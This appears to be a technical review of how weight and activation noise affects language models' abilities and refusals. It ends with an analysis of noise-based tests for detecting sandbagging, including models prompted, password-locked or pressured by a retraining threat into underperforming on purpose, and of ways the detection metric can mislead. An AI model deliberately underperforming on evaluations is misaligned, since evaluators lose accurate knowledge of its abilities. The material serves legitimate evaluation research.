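In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of four open chat models to test how well they still refused harmful requests. They scaled the noise in each layer so that its norm was a fraction α of the norm of the layer's weights, which makes α the relative noise, σ/w. They varied α from −0.5 to 0.5, where a negative value means subtracting the same random values.

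The models kept refusing harmful requests when α was small, but Peng and colleagues describe a sharp, step-like drop in refusals as α increased. They write that ability, by contrast, peaks in the original model and declines gradually as the noise grows. This appears to contradict the plateaus that Chen and colleagues later found for mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of measure. They say Peng and colleagues used benchmarks based on log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct text. Log-likelihood can change slightly with every change to the weights, so the curve should be smooth. A benchmark that checks a written answer records only success or failure, and small changes in probability often don't change the answer. As support, Chen and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B has a smooth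 curve on a likelihood-based benchmark but plateaus on the other benchmarks.

That comparison is convincing for Qwen2.5-7B, but it may not explain the earlier result. Peng and colleagues measured ability in one model, LLaMA2-7B-chat, along one random direction and on three MMLU subjects: abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy. They gave the model five worked examples before each question, but they do not state that they scored the answers by log-likelihood. They report perplexity, which is based on log-likelihood, only in a separate check of whether the noisy model still wrote fluently.

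A common way to score MMLU is to mark a question correct if the model gives the right answer letter a higher probability than the other three. This method uses probabilities, but each question is still scored as right or wrong. If Peng and colleagues scored their questions this way, the difference in measures that Chen and colleagues describe largely disappears.

The curves that Peng and colleagues measured are also too coarse to rule out a plateau, because they sampled α at intervals of 0.05. If the weights of Qwen2.5-7B had an RMS of 0.02 (again an illustrative figure), its MMLU plateau up to σ = 0.0015 would correspond to a relative noise of 7.5%. Only one of their noisy points on each side of the original model would fall within such a plateau.

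Two of the three MMLU subjects also have only 100 test questions each, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Abstract algebra scores peaked at α = 0.2, and foreign policy scores were slightly higher at α = 0.15 than with no noise, which doesn't match the summary that performance peaks in the original model. Chance could easily produce such bumps. The three curves are weak evidence for a general law of gradual decline, and they do not seriously conflict with the plateaus in the larger benchmarks.

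Peng and colleagues' text samples show more clearly what moderate noise does. In one, the model had to calculate a company's total spending if it invested $8,000 in the first year and half as much in the second. At α = −0.25 the noisy model correctly answered $12,000, but it also started to comply with a request for a tutorial on computer viruses. At α = 0.25 it refused that request, and it began its answer to the arithmetic problem by calling the question unclear. At −0.5 and 0.5 it produced gibberish. Perplexity stayed low until the noise exceeded about 40% of the norm of the weights, so a model can still write fluent sentences at noise levels well above those at which its answers begin to go wrong.

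### Why likelihood falls smoothly

A standard approximation describes how likelihood responds to small amounts of noise. Let L be the loss, the average negative log-likelihood per token, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. After adding noise ε to the weights θ,

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀε + ½εᵀHε.

The vector g contains the slope of the loss for each weight. H, called the Hessian, is a matrix of curvatures, which describe how quickly those slopes change. Averaged over many noise draws, the slope term is zero because positive and negative values of ε are equally likely. The terms that combine two different weights also average to zero, because their noise is independent. Only the curvature along each individual weight remains:

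expected rise in loss ≈ (σ²/2) × tr(H),

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of those curvatures. Doubling σ should therefore quadruple the rise in loss. The formula contains no threshold, but it does give a curve that starts out nearly flat, because the square of a small number is very small.

This can be checked against data from Chen and colleagues, who trained a 127-million-parameter GPT-2-type model and measured its loss on ordinary web text at eight noise scales. Without noise, the loss was 3.05. The last column of the table below uses tr(H) = 1,600, chosen so that the formula matches the measured rise in loss at σ = 0.01.

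| σ | Measured loss | Measured rise | Rise predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.010 | 3.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.015 | 3.29 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.020 | 3.68 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.025 | 4.62 | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.030 | 6.08 | 3.03 | 0.72 |
| 0.035 | 7.41 | 4.36 | 0.98 |

The formula works up to about σ = 0.01 and then increasingly underestimates the damage. By σ = 0.03, the measured rise in loss is more than four times the predicted rise. The approximation holds only close to the original weights, and larger noise evidently moves this model into a region where the loss climbs much faster. So even though the likelihood curve is smooth, it starts gently and then steepens.

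The early rise in loss is small in practical terms. A loss of 3.05 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token is 4.7%. This falls to 4.4% at σ = 0.01 and 2.5% at σ = 0.02. If the correct token was well ahead of the other tokens, a drop of this size would usually leave it ranked first.

### Why right-or-wrong scores drop suddenly

Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. A model that always picks the most probable token picks the one with the highest logit. The margin, m, is the difference between the correct token's logit and that of its closest competitor. When m is 4, the correct token is about 55 times as probable as the competitor.

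Suppose that noise in the model adds a Gaussian error with standard deviation s to this margin. The competitor overtakes the correct token only if the error is negative and larger than m. The probability of this is

P = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below x. When s is much smaller than m, P is close to zero, and the answer stays the same even though its probability has changed.

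Suppose a longer answer contains 100 critical tokens, such as the digits in a calculation or the variable names in a program, and a mistake in any one of them makes the whole answer wrong. If the errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, the answer is correct with probability (1 − P)¹⁰⁰. The results below assume a margin of 4 for every token.

| Noise in the margin, s | One-token answer correct | Answer with 100 critical tokens correct |
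|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.997% | 99.7% |
| 1.5 | 99.6% | 68% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 10% |
| 2.5 | 94.5% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 90.9% | under 0.01% |

For the same model and the same noise, doubling s from 1 to 2 reduces the long answer's chance of success from 99.7% to 10%, while the one-token answer's chance only falls to 97.7%. The model becomes slightly less reliable at each token, and the added risk of error compounds over the long answer.

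This resembles the coding results for Qwen2.5-7B. Raising s by a third, from 1.5 to 2, takes the long answer from 68% to 10%. In the HumanEval sweep, raising σ by just over a fifth, from 0.0045 to 0.0055, reduced the score from 61% to 13% of its original value. The calculation shows that accumulated token errors could produce a collapse about as steep as the measured one without any sudden change inside the model, but it doesn't prove that they caused it.

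Real margins vary, which makes the average curve more gradual. Suppose half of the questions in a one-token multiple-choice test have a margin of 1 and half have a margin of 4. The model would answer about 92% of them correctly at s = 1 and about 83% at s = 2, with most of the early errors on the small-margin questions. Noise can also correct some of the original model's wrong answers where the margin was small, which offsets part of the loss. MMLU scores can therefore decline gradually, with small bumps, even when every question counts as right or wrong. The sloping shoulder of the coding curve may have a similar cause, with the programs that have the smallest margins failing first.

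Weight noise causes similar errors for similar inputs, so mistakes on different tokens are not fully independent. If the error were identical for all 100 tokens, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the long answer at s = 2 would have the same 97.7% chance as the short one. Actual answers lie between this and the 10% calculated for independent errors. However, the formula considers only one competing token. A model chooses from tens of thousands, and several close competitors would make a mistake more likely.

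Recovery has the opposite effect, since a model that notices a wrong digit may correct it. Many words in an answer also aren't critical. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a request for help hacking a government database. They made nine noised versions of Qwen2.5-7B, at a stated σ of 0.01, and had each always choose its most probable token, so only the noise could change the output. All nine versions still refused, but their wording differed. One refused in a single short sentence before giving its reasons, while another offered advice on protecting data.

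Chen and colleagues conclude that the plateau reflects a deeper stability of meaning, and not only noise too small to change the top-ranked token. Their example shows that individual tokens change on the plateau. But it is a single prompt, and refusals are highly standardised, so one can be worded in many ways without changing its meaning. A proof or a program may leave much less room for variation. The example suggests that the margin calculation should count only the tokens that matter, which may be far fewer than the tokens in the answer.

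### Noise in the activations

In experiments with activation noise, performance also holds steady at first and then falls steeply, though these experiments used smaller samples. Shahani and Scheutz tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They added noise throughout the model and gave it 15 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. They limited each answer to 16,384 tokens and averaged the results over five runs.

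| σ | Correct | Arithmetic errors | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.004 | 3.2 | 3 | 8.8 |
| 0.005 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.006 | 3.8 | 2 | 9.2 |
| 0.007 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| 0.008 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 11.8 |
| 0.009 | 1.4 | 1 | 12.6 |

The average number of correct answers hardly changed up to σ = 0.006, then fell from 3.8 to 0.8 by σ = 0.008. With 15 problems and five runs, each average near 4 has a standard error of up to about 0.8, so chance could easily explain the dip at 0.004, the slight rise at 0.005 and the small recovery at 0.009. The drop after 0.006 is probably real, but the table doesn't show very precisely where it starts.

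Even without noise, the model failed to finish 10 of the 15 problems within the token limit. The score therefore depends on how many tokens the model needs as well as on its mathematical ability, and most of the later decline comes from more unfinished answers. Shahani and Scheutz found that the noisy model usually chose the right equations and ordered its steps logically, but made local mistakes in arithmetic or substitution. This is consistent with noise disturbing individual tokens before it damages the general method. A higher token limit might have let the model correct some of these mistakes and so changed the response curve.

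In a separate experiment on harmful requests, Shahani and Scheutz looked for a noise level that produced coherent but unsafe answers. Qwen2.5-7B was the only model they tested that went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no output at the noise levels they tried. This shows that activation noise can abruptly end a model's ability to write anything useful, but it doesn't show that Qwen2.5-7B has no intermediate level of mathematical ability.

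The password-locked mathematics model mentioned earlier also had a threshold. When the prompt included the password, adding a random vector to one layer left the model's score roughly unchanged until the vector passed a certain length, after which the score fell. This threshold was lower at later layers, perhaps because fewer layers remained to undo the disturbance.

Direct measurements of activations support this idea. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually changed the residual stream after the first layer from the vector for one prompt to the vector for another. In trained models, the output changed little within a stable region, then changed quickly at its boundary. The path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of units changed sign along the way. Models with random weights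 had no stable regions. The boundaries became sharper as training progressed and as models grew, and Chen and colleagues also found clearer plateaus in larger models.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) studied the same resistance in six models, including Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and the newer Qwen3-1.7B. They rotated the last token's activation vector at an early layer by a chosen angle, without changing its length, and measured how far the vector near the end of the model moved. Small rotations had little effect. The researchers measured near the end because earlier work had found these activation plateaus to be more pronounced when more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement.

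The direction of the disturbance affected the result. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim constructed directions for particular concepts by comparing pairs of prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma-2-9B, the two concept directions they used as an example had a stronger effect than random directions of the same size. They then mixed pairs of concept directions and looked for the point at which the plateau ended. The results fit the rule

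(a₁/t₁)ᵖ + (a₂/t₂)ᵖ = 1,

where a₁ and a₂ are the sizes of the disturbance in the two directions, and t₁ and t₂ are the sizes at which each direction would end the plateau by itself. If p is 2, only the overall size matters once each direction's own sensitivity is taken into account. Random directions gave a p of about 2, but concept directions gave about 2.3.

With p = 2.3 and two equally sensitive directions, a disturbance split evenly between them has to be about 5% larger than one in a single direction to end the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested only pairs, but if the rule also held for 1,000 equally sensitive directions, an evenly split disturbance would have to be about 57% larger. Random noise is spread over a very large number of directions, which may be one reason why models tolerate so much of it.

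These activation experiments measure a continuous change inside the model or in its output, so right-or-wrong scoring can't be the only reason for the plateaus. They also suggest correcting the margin calculation, because the comparison with the coding results treated the error s as proportional to σ. If later layers suppress small disturbances, s will grow more slowly than σ at first, then faster once the disturbances are too large to suppress. This would lengthen the plateau and make the collapse steeper. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used texts of only five tokens and did not measure benchmark scores, so the size of this effect on a full test is unknown.

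The benchmark curves come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, all released by early 2025. The trend towards wider plateaus in larger models may continue in the much more capable systems of 2026, but we can't tell from these measurements. Newer models also tend to write longer chains of reasoning, which could narrow the plateaus because there are more critical tokens that noise could disrupt.

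## Why the same noise hurts some models, tasks and draws more than others

Two models with the same architecture and parameter count can respond very differently to the same noise, because training affects how much noise a model can tolerate. Within a single model, the damage depends on which weights and tokens the noise affects. Even two noise draws of the same size can produce different scores.

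### Length of pretraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that models become more sensitive to noise over the course of pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. The researchers trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens of web text, then added Gaussian noise to the weights and measured the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token.

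The noise for each parameter was set to γ times the standard deviation of the distribution from which its initial value was drawn. For a given model and γ, the amount of noise was therefore the same however long the model had trained. At every γ, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of training tokens.

Longer training also lowers a model's perplexity before noise is added. At first this gain outweighs the added sensitivity to noise, so the noised model improves too. Beyond some number of tokens, further training makes the noised model worse. This point comes earlier when the noise is larger.

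Results from fine-tuning, which also changes the weights, suggest the problem extends to larger models. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better before fine-tuning than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower than the other checkpoint on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on a science benchmark. Fine-tuning changes aren't random, so this is only indirect evidence about noise.

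A simplified network helps to explain the trend. It has two matrices, which together learn a linear function in d dimensions, one feature at a time, starting with the strongest. Suppose that Gaussian noise with standard deviation γ disturbs both matrices. Learning a feature of strength s removes s² from the squared error, but it also gives the noise something new to disturb, which adds about 2dγ²s. The net change is

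(2dγ² − s) × s.

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the noised network's error by 3, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Late in training, only weak features remain to be learned, so each new one raises the noised network's error.

Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend. In their experiments the plateau gradually widened during pretraining, and they suggest that training for longer than usual could make a model more robust. The two groups may have studied different stretches of training. A common rule of thumb recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues trained their 30-million-parameter model on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter, while Chen and colleagues used about 160 in their main pretraining experiments. If Chen and colleagues observed the widening over runs of that length, their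 measurements ended roughly where Springer and colleagues' began, and a plateau could widen early in training and narrow later.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may also matter. It usually falls during a run, so checkpoints from the same run differ in learning rate as well as training length. Springer and colleagues removed this difference in their small models by training a separate model for each token count and lowering its learning rate to zero.

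Larger Qwen2.5 models have wider plateaus, but training length may explain part of the difference. The developers trained the family on up to 18 trillion tokens. If every size received that many, the 0.5-billion-parameter model saw about 36,000 tokens per parameter and the 32-billion-parameter model about 560. The small model might then be fragile partly because it was trained on so many more tokens relative to its size. The OLMo results fit this explanation, since the decline after fine-tuning appeared in the 1-billion-parameter model beyond 2.5 trillion tokens but not in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion. A proper test would require models of several sizes trained on the same number of tokens per parameter.

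Shahani and Scheutz found no consistent relationship between model size and robustness to activation noise. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma chat model began to give harmful answers at lower noise than the 2-billion one, while the newer 27-billion Gemma-2 tolerated far more noise than either. Differences in the magnitude of the models' activations could again explain much of this.

### Fine-tuning

Shahani and Scheutz also tested whether more fine-tuning makes a skill harder to disrupt. They trained nine versions of Gemma 2B on problems from GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, varying the number of distinct problems (70, 700 or 7,000) and the number of passes through the data (1, 5 or 10). Every pass contained 7,000 examples, so the smaller sets were repeated within each pass. They then ran eight trials of each version with activation noise, over the same range as for the Gemma 2B chat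 model (σ from 0.10 to 0.20).

Versions with more extensive training scored higher before the noise increased, but under high noise the scores converged. Among the versions trained for a single pass, the one that had seen 7,000 distinct problems was a partial exception, because it kept a higher score while declining at a similar rate. With only 70 distinct problems, extra passes made no difference even before the noise increased.

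Shahani and Scheutz conclude that noise disrupts the changes made by fine-tuning and leaves the deeper results of pretraining intact. The convergence of the models' scores is weak evidence for this, because strong enough noise must push every model towards chance level, which is near zero on GSM8K. The evidence would be stronger if the fine-tuned versions levelled off at the original model's score under the same noise.

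Measurements by Chen and colleagues also suggest that noise does not simply undo fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, the weights moved a total distance of 3.14. Weight noise with σ = 0.003 moves them about 251, or 80 times as far, but almost at right angles to the fine-tuning change. The noise's component along that direction is typically only 0.003, about a thousandth of the change itself. Noise therefore leaves the change in place and damages the model by disturbing the calculations around it. A recently learned skill may still fail first if the model's margins on it are small.

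### Sensitive layers, weights and tokens

Engineers who build analog chips have studied where noise does the most damage. An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and multiplies by passing a current through the cell. The chip can't set conductances precisely, so the stored weights contain noise that stays fixed until someone rewrites the cells. The converters between digital and analog signals also add rounding errors to the activations.

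*Heterogeneous Mapping for Analog In-Memory Computing Accelerators* (2026) simulated noisy analog storage for one weight matrix at a time, kept the rest of the model at full precision, and averaged the rise in perplexity over ten noise draws. An attention layer's query and key matrices determine how much each token takes from earlier ones, its value matrix determines what information the token takes, and its output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. In blocks 2 to 10, disturbing an output matrix raised perplexity by less than 0.22, while disturbing a query, key or value matrix raised it by about 1 to 3.

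If these effects added up, noise in all nine output matrices would raise perplexity by less than 2, and noise in the 27 other attention matrices would raise it by between 27 and 81. The real total could be higher, because errors in several layers can reinforce one another.

The ranking of layers may depend on the kind of noise. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) presents a method for assigning precision to different parts of an analog chip and compares it with a design that gives extra converter precision to the attention output matrices, the value matrices and the last matrix of each feed-forward network. The attention output matrices tolerated noise well in the other experiment, but that experiment mainly disturbed the weights, while converter errors enter after the multiplication.

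*SMART-AIMC* also compares ways of predicting which parts of LLaMA-2-7B need protection. A measure that combined the curvature of the loss with how converter noise spreads worked better than curvature or activation size alone. This makes sense because the harm an error does depends on both its size and how strongly the loss responds to it.

The effect of noise also depends on how often the model uses the part being disturbed. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts, so adding noise to a few experts would leave many tokens almost unaffected. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) studies two such models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Attention and the other parts that process every token typically hold 5 to 6% of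 the parameters, but they are highly sensitive to noise.

The same paper found that experts containing neurons with large weights are especially sensitive. This may not hold for noise with a uniform σ, because analog noise grows with the weights. On one chip, its measured standard deviation rose from about 1.4% of the largest weight in a column, for weights near zero, to nearly 12% for the largest weight.

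One unusually large weight can also make a whole column of an analog chip noisier. Suppose the noise is 2% of the column's largest weight and a typical weight is 0.02. If the largest weight is 0.1, the noise is 0.002, or 10% of a typical weight. If the largest is 1, the noise is 0.02, as big as a typical weight. By contrast, Gaussian noise with the same σ of 0.002 for every weight would change that large weight by only about 0.2%. It can therefore leave such a weight almost intact even if the model depends heavily on it, whereas deleting the weight might be disastrous.

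Noise does far more damage in some tokens than in others. When a model has little relevant text to attend to, it often puts most of its attention on the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) examines noise in the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens. Noise in the first token's key can affect attention at every later position. Noise harmed predictions most near the start of the text, hardly at all in the middle, and more again near the most recent tokens, which carry the local context. Two activation-noise experiments with the same σ could therefore give quite different results if only one of them disturbs the first token.

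### Models trained to tolerate noise

Training with noise can make a model much more robust to it. At each training step, Chen and colleagues' Gaussian-augmented optimizer (GO) adds fresh noise to the weights, calculates which change would lower the noised model's loss, and applies that change to the original weights. The model therefore learns weights that still work well after small random changes.

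They trained a small GPT-2-type model using noise with σ = 0.01. For comparison, they trained the same model with AdamW, the standard optimizer used for the loss figures in the previous section, and with two other methods that can improve robustness. Sharpness-aware minimization trains against an estimate of the most damaging small change to the weights, and continuous dropout multiplies activations by random values. The table shows the loss on web text after adding noise to the weights, with each comparison method at its strongest tested setting.

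| Training method | σ = 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.13 | 3.68 | 6.08 | 7.41 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 3.08 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 4.08 | 5.01 |
| Continuous dropout | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.46 | 3.72 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 3.36 | 3.52 |

GO gave a slightly worse model than AdamW without noise, but noise at σ = 0.035 raised its loss by 0.41, compared with 4.36 for AdamW. The benefit held at noise levels well above those used in training. In a longer run of 300,000 steps, GO's loss without noise was only 0.03 higher than AdamW's (2.97 against 2.94). Continuous dropout gave almost as much protection, but its loss without noise was noticeably higher.

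The curvature formula from the previous section helps explain the improvement. Small noise does less harm where the total curvature, tr(H), is low, so training with noise favours such weights. The value of tr(H) is about 400 for GO and 1,600 for AdamW, and for GO the formula remains accurate up to about σ = 0.02 instead of 0.01. Some of the gain could come from larger weights, which would make the same σ smaller relative to them.

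Developers of analog chips use the same idea, usually training a network normally and then training it further with simulated chip noise added as it computes its outputs. *Memory Is All You Need* (2024), a survey of computing in memory, cites evidence that large neural networks retrained this way can stay within 1% of their original accuracy, even after the stored weights have drifted. That figure isn't specific to language models, and generating long answers may be harder to protect from noise than the classification tasks common in earlier chip research.

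Retraining a whole language model takes a lot of compute, so some researchers train only a small adapter. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) keeps the main weights on noisy analog hardware and the adapter's weights in accurate digital memory. Training needs only the noise's statistical profile, not the exact error in each weight. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026), Li, Wu and Chen put the adapter on analog hardware too. They rescale the inputs to reduce errors and save up small updates until they are large enough for the hardware to store. In tests on Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, their method consistently raised the probability the models assigned to text held back from training.

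These adapters suggest that fine-tuning a model for a task after weakening it with noise may restore some of its ability, even though the noise in the original weights hasn't changed.

### Differences between noise draws

Shahani and Scheutz give unusually detailed data on how much results vary between seeds. They tested seven chat models with 12 seeds at each noise level and recorded the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer. Without noise, each model gave the same result for every seed, so the variation came from the noise. The table shows each model's results at its highest noise level, with means and standard deviations recalculated from the individual trials.

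| Model | Parameters | σ | Mean unsafe rate | Range over 12 seeds | Standard deviation (points) | Expected from independent prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2B | 0.2 | 31% | 27–38% | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6B | 0.01 | 35% | 29–43% | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemma | 7B | 0.08 | 26% | 24–32% | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2 | 7B | 0.0035 | 19% | 12–26% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3 | 8B | 0.0075 | 32% | 26–39% | 4.6 | 4.7 |
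| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 0.0095 | 31% | 21–40% | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-2 | 27B | 1.0 | 16% | 8–20% | 3.8 | 3.7 |

The last column assumes 100 prompts per trial, as the whole-number percentages suggest, and an independent chance of an unsafe answer on each prompt. The observed spread is mostly similar to the values in that column or smaller. It doesn't shrink with model size in these results, since the largest model varied more than either of the smaller Gemma models. But seven models from different families are too few to rule out a modest trend, and these trials measured unsafe answers rather than ability.

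A small experiment with the DeepSeek-trained Llama model gives some evidence about ability. Shahani and Scheutz gave it the 15 contest problems again, this time with a partly incorrect attempt at each solution. Without noise, it solved three problems with every seed. At σ = 0.008, it solved four with one seed and at most one with each of the other four. With so few problems, a difference of this size could easily be chance.

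In both experiments, the noise changed on every forward pass, so errors on different questions had a chance to average out. Fixed weight noise may behave differently because every question goes to the same damaged model. If p is the average probability of a correct answer, n the number of questions and ρ the correlation between results on different questions across noise draws, the variance of the score is

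p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With p = 0.3 and independent results (ρ = 0), the standard deviation across draws is 4.6 percentage points for 100 questions and 1.4 for 1,000. With a correlation of only ρ = 0.05, it is about 11 points for 100 questions and about 10 for 1,000. Adding questions barely reduces the variation between draws when results are correlated like this, so the experimenter needs to test more draws to estimate the average effect of the noise.

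Chen and colleagues nevertheless found nearly identical response curves for different draws of weight noise. We would expect some agreement, partly because the total length of the noise hardly varies. For 7 billion weights, it typically differs between draws by less than a thousandth of a percent, so the draws differ almost entirely in direction. The length varies even less in larger models, but their scores may not become more consistent, because some directions do more harm than others.

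Differences between noise directions should matter least on the plateau, where a somewhat more harmful draw leaves the score unchanged, but they can matter a great deal during the collapse. On the steepest part of Qwen2.5-7B's coding curve, a draw that acted as if it were 5% stronger than another would leave the score about 17 percentage points lower. This makes it hard to set a model to a chosen level of ability.

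## What sandbagging detection studies show about how noise degrades a model

Sandbagging studies can show whether noise damages everything a model does at the same rate. In the simplest experiments, the honest model and the sandbagging model have identical weights and differ only in whether they are instructed to answer well or badly. If noise raises the score under the instruction to answer badly while the score under the other instruction holds steady, it has probably disrupted the underperformance before the ability to answer well.

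Tice and colleagues interpret their results this way. The interpretation holds up well for some of their experiments, but the improvement ratio φ can also rise when a model has recovered no ability.

### Three ways of making a model underperform

For each test, Tice and colleagues ran the sweep described earlier (100 noise levels, up to σ = 0.01) five times and took the highest φ, in effect picking the best of about 500 noised models. They ran most tests five times and averaged the results.

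In the prompted experiments, the model received an instruction to answer incorrectly. The multiple-choice benchmarks included MMLU, AI2 (grade-school science) and WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. GSM8K contains mathematics problems with written answers. Two password-locked models took the same kind of test with and without the password.

The last experiment gave Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, a reason to underperform but no instruction to do so. The system prompt asked for the model's best performance, but before each GSM8K problem the model saw a developer's note. It warned that if the model answered more than 5% of the arithmetic questions correctly, the developers would not deploy it and would train away its knowledge of arithmetic. In the control condition, the note penalised scores below 95% instead.

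| Model | Setting | Benchmark | Honest φ | Sandbagging φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Prompted | AI2 | 1.03 | 1.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | Prompted | WMDP | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | Prompted | GSM8K | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B | Prompted | GSM8K | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Phi-3-mini | Prompted | MMLU | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Phi-3-medium | Prompted | AI2 | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompted | MMLU | 1.03 | 1.56 |
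| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Password-locked | GSM8K | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | Password-locked | WMDP | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large | Incentive only | GSM8K | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The honest models had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14 across all the tests, and the sandbagging models had ratios of at least 1.18. The difference was statistically significant for every combination of model and benchmark that Tice and colleagues measured repeatedly. They ran the Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral Large tests only once because of the cost.

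They also trained a small decision-tree classifier to recognise sandbagging from φ alone, holding out one model at a time for testing. Its accuracy averaged 96% across the models with five sweeps per test, and 85% with one. The 96% average counts each model equally, although Llama-3.1-70B had six results and Llama-3-8B had 50. Weighting by the number of results lowers it to about 95%. The honest models in the comparison were all working normally, so the classifier never had to distinguish a sandbagging model from one that underperforms by accident.

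### What else can raise the improvement ratio

φ cannot fall below 1, because the sweep includes σ = 0 and the best score is therefore at least as high as the score without noise. An honest model that got worse at every noise level would have a φ of exactly 1, as Phi-3-mini did on MMLU. The honest ratios therefore show only that noise rarely helps much.

Picking the best of many scores also rewards luck, which by the earlier calculation can give an honest model a φ of about 1.08. Little of such a gain may survive on new questions. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) drew 300 random changes to a model's weights, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of questions, and tested those 20 on a separate set. On GSM8K, the search found some lasting improvements in 12 of 18 models, but on average only 20% of the selected changes still beat the original model.

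If any rise counts as an improvement, changes with no real effect would beat the original on new questions nearly half the time. The 20% rate is well below that, so most of the selected changes were probably slightly harmful. A sandbagging test could take the same precaution by choosing the best noise on half of the questions and calculating φ on the other half. Calculated this way, φ could fall below 1.

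Chance also affects φ more when the starting score is low. Five extra correct answers out of 100 give a φ of 1.07 if the model started at 75%, but 1.5 if it started at 10%. Sandbagging models start lower by design, so comparing their ratios with those of honest models exaggerates the difference.

Noise can also raise a score on a multiple-choice test by making the answers random. A model that recognises the correct answer and avoids it can score far below 25%, the chance level for four-option questions. If noise stops the model's answers from depending on which option is correct, the score rises towards 25%, even though the model is no better at answering.

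Phi-3-medium is the clearest case. Its φ of 10.3 on AI2 implies that it scored less than 10% without noise, since no score can exceed 100%. Random answers would then give a φ above 2.5 on average. These experiments used a reduced version of AI2 with 100 questions, on which the best of 500 sets of random answers would score about 38%. If the original score was 3.5%, a noised score of 36% would give a φ of 10.3, and random answers could explain it. A rise from 9% to 93% would give the same φ, but random answers could not plausibly explain that.

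Gan and colleagues give a formula for the lowest score that a model can expect without using its knowledge. Suppose a share p_c of the questions have c as the correct letter, and the model chooses letter c for a share q_c of its answers. If its choices are unrelated to the correct answers, its expected score is

p_A q_A + p_B q_B + p_C q_C + p_D q_D.

This is never lower than the smallest p_c, which is close to 25% when the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. A score clearly below that shows that the model is using knowledge of the correct answers to avoid them. Gan and colleagues observed this in Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both fell to 1.2% when prompted to score low. If noise merely randomised such a model's answers, its score would rise to about 25% and φ would be about 21.

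Phi-3-medium's score without noise was already strong evidence of sandbagging, because random guessing on 100 four-option questions scores below 10% in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. Adding noise was hardly necessary for detection, and the size of the ratio reflects how faithfully the model followed the instruction more than it reflects the effect of the noise.

The instructions differed between models, which affects how to interpret φ. The prompt asked the Phi-3 models to get the "vast majority" of questions wrong, but it asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to get about three quarters wrong, which is chance level. If Llama-3-8B scored 25% on AI2, its φ of 1.97 corresponds to a noised score of 49%, well above even the luckiest random guessing. If it got more questions wrong than asked and scored 15%, the same φ corresponds to only 30%.

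*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) studies small models that, when prompted to sandbag, favour certain answer positions whatever the order of the options, rather than seeking out wrong answers. A model that always picks the same letter scores about 25%, and randomising its answers wouldn't change that. If noise raised such a model's score well above 25%, that would be good evidence that the noise had restored some use of the model's knowledge.

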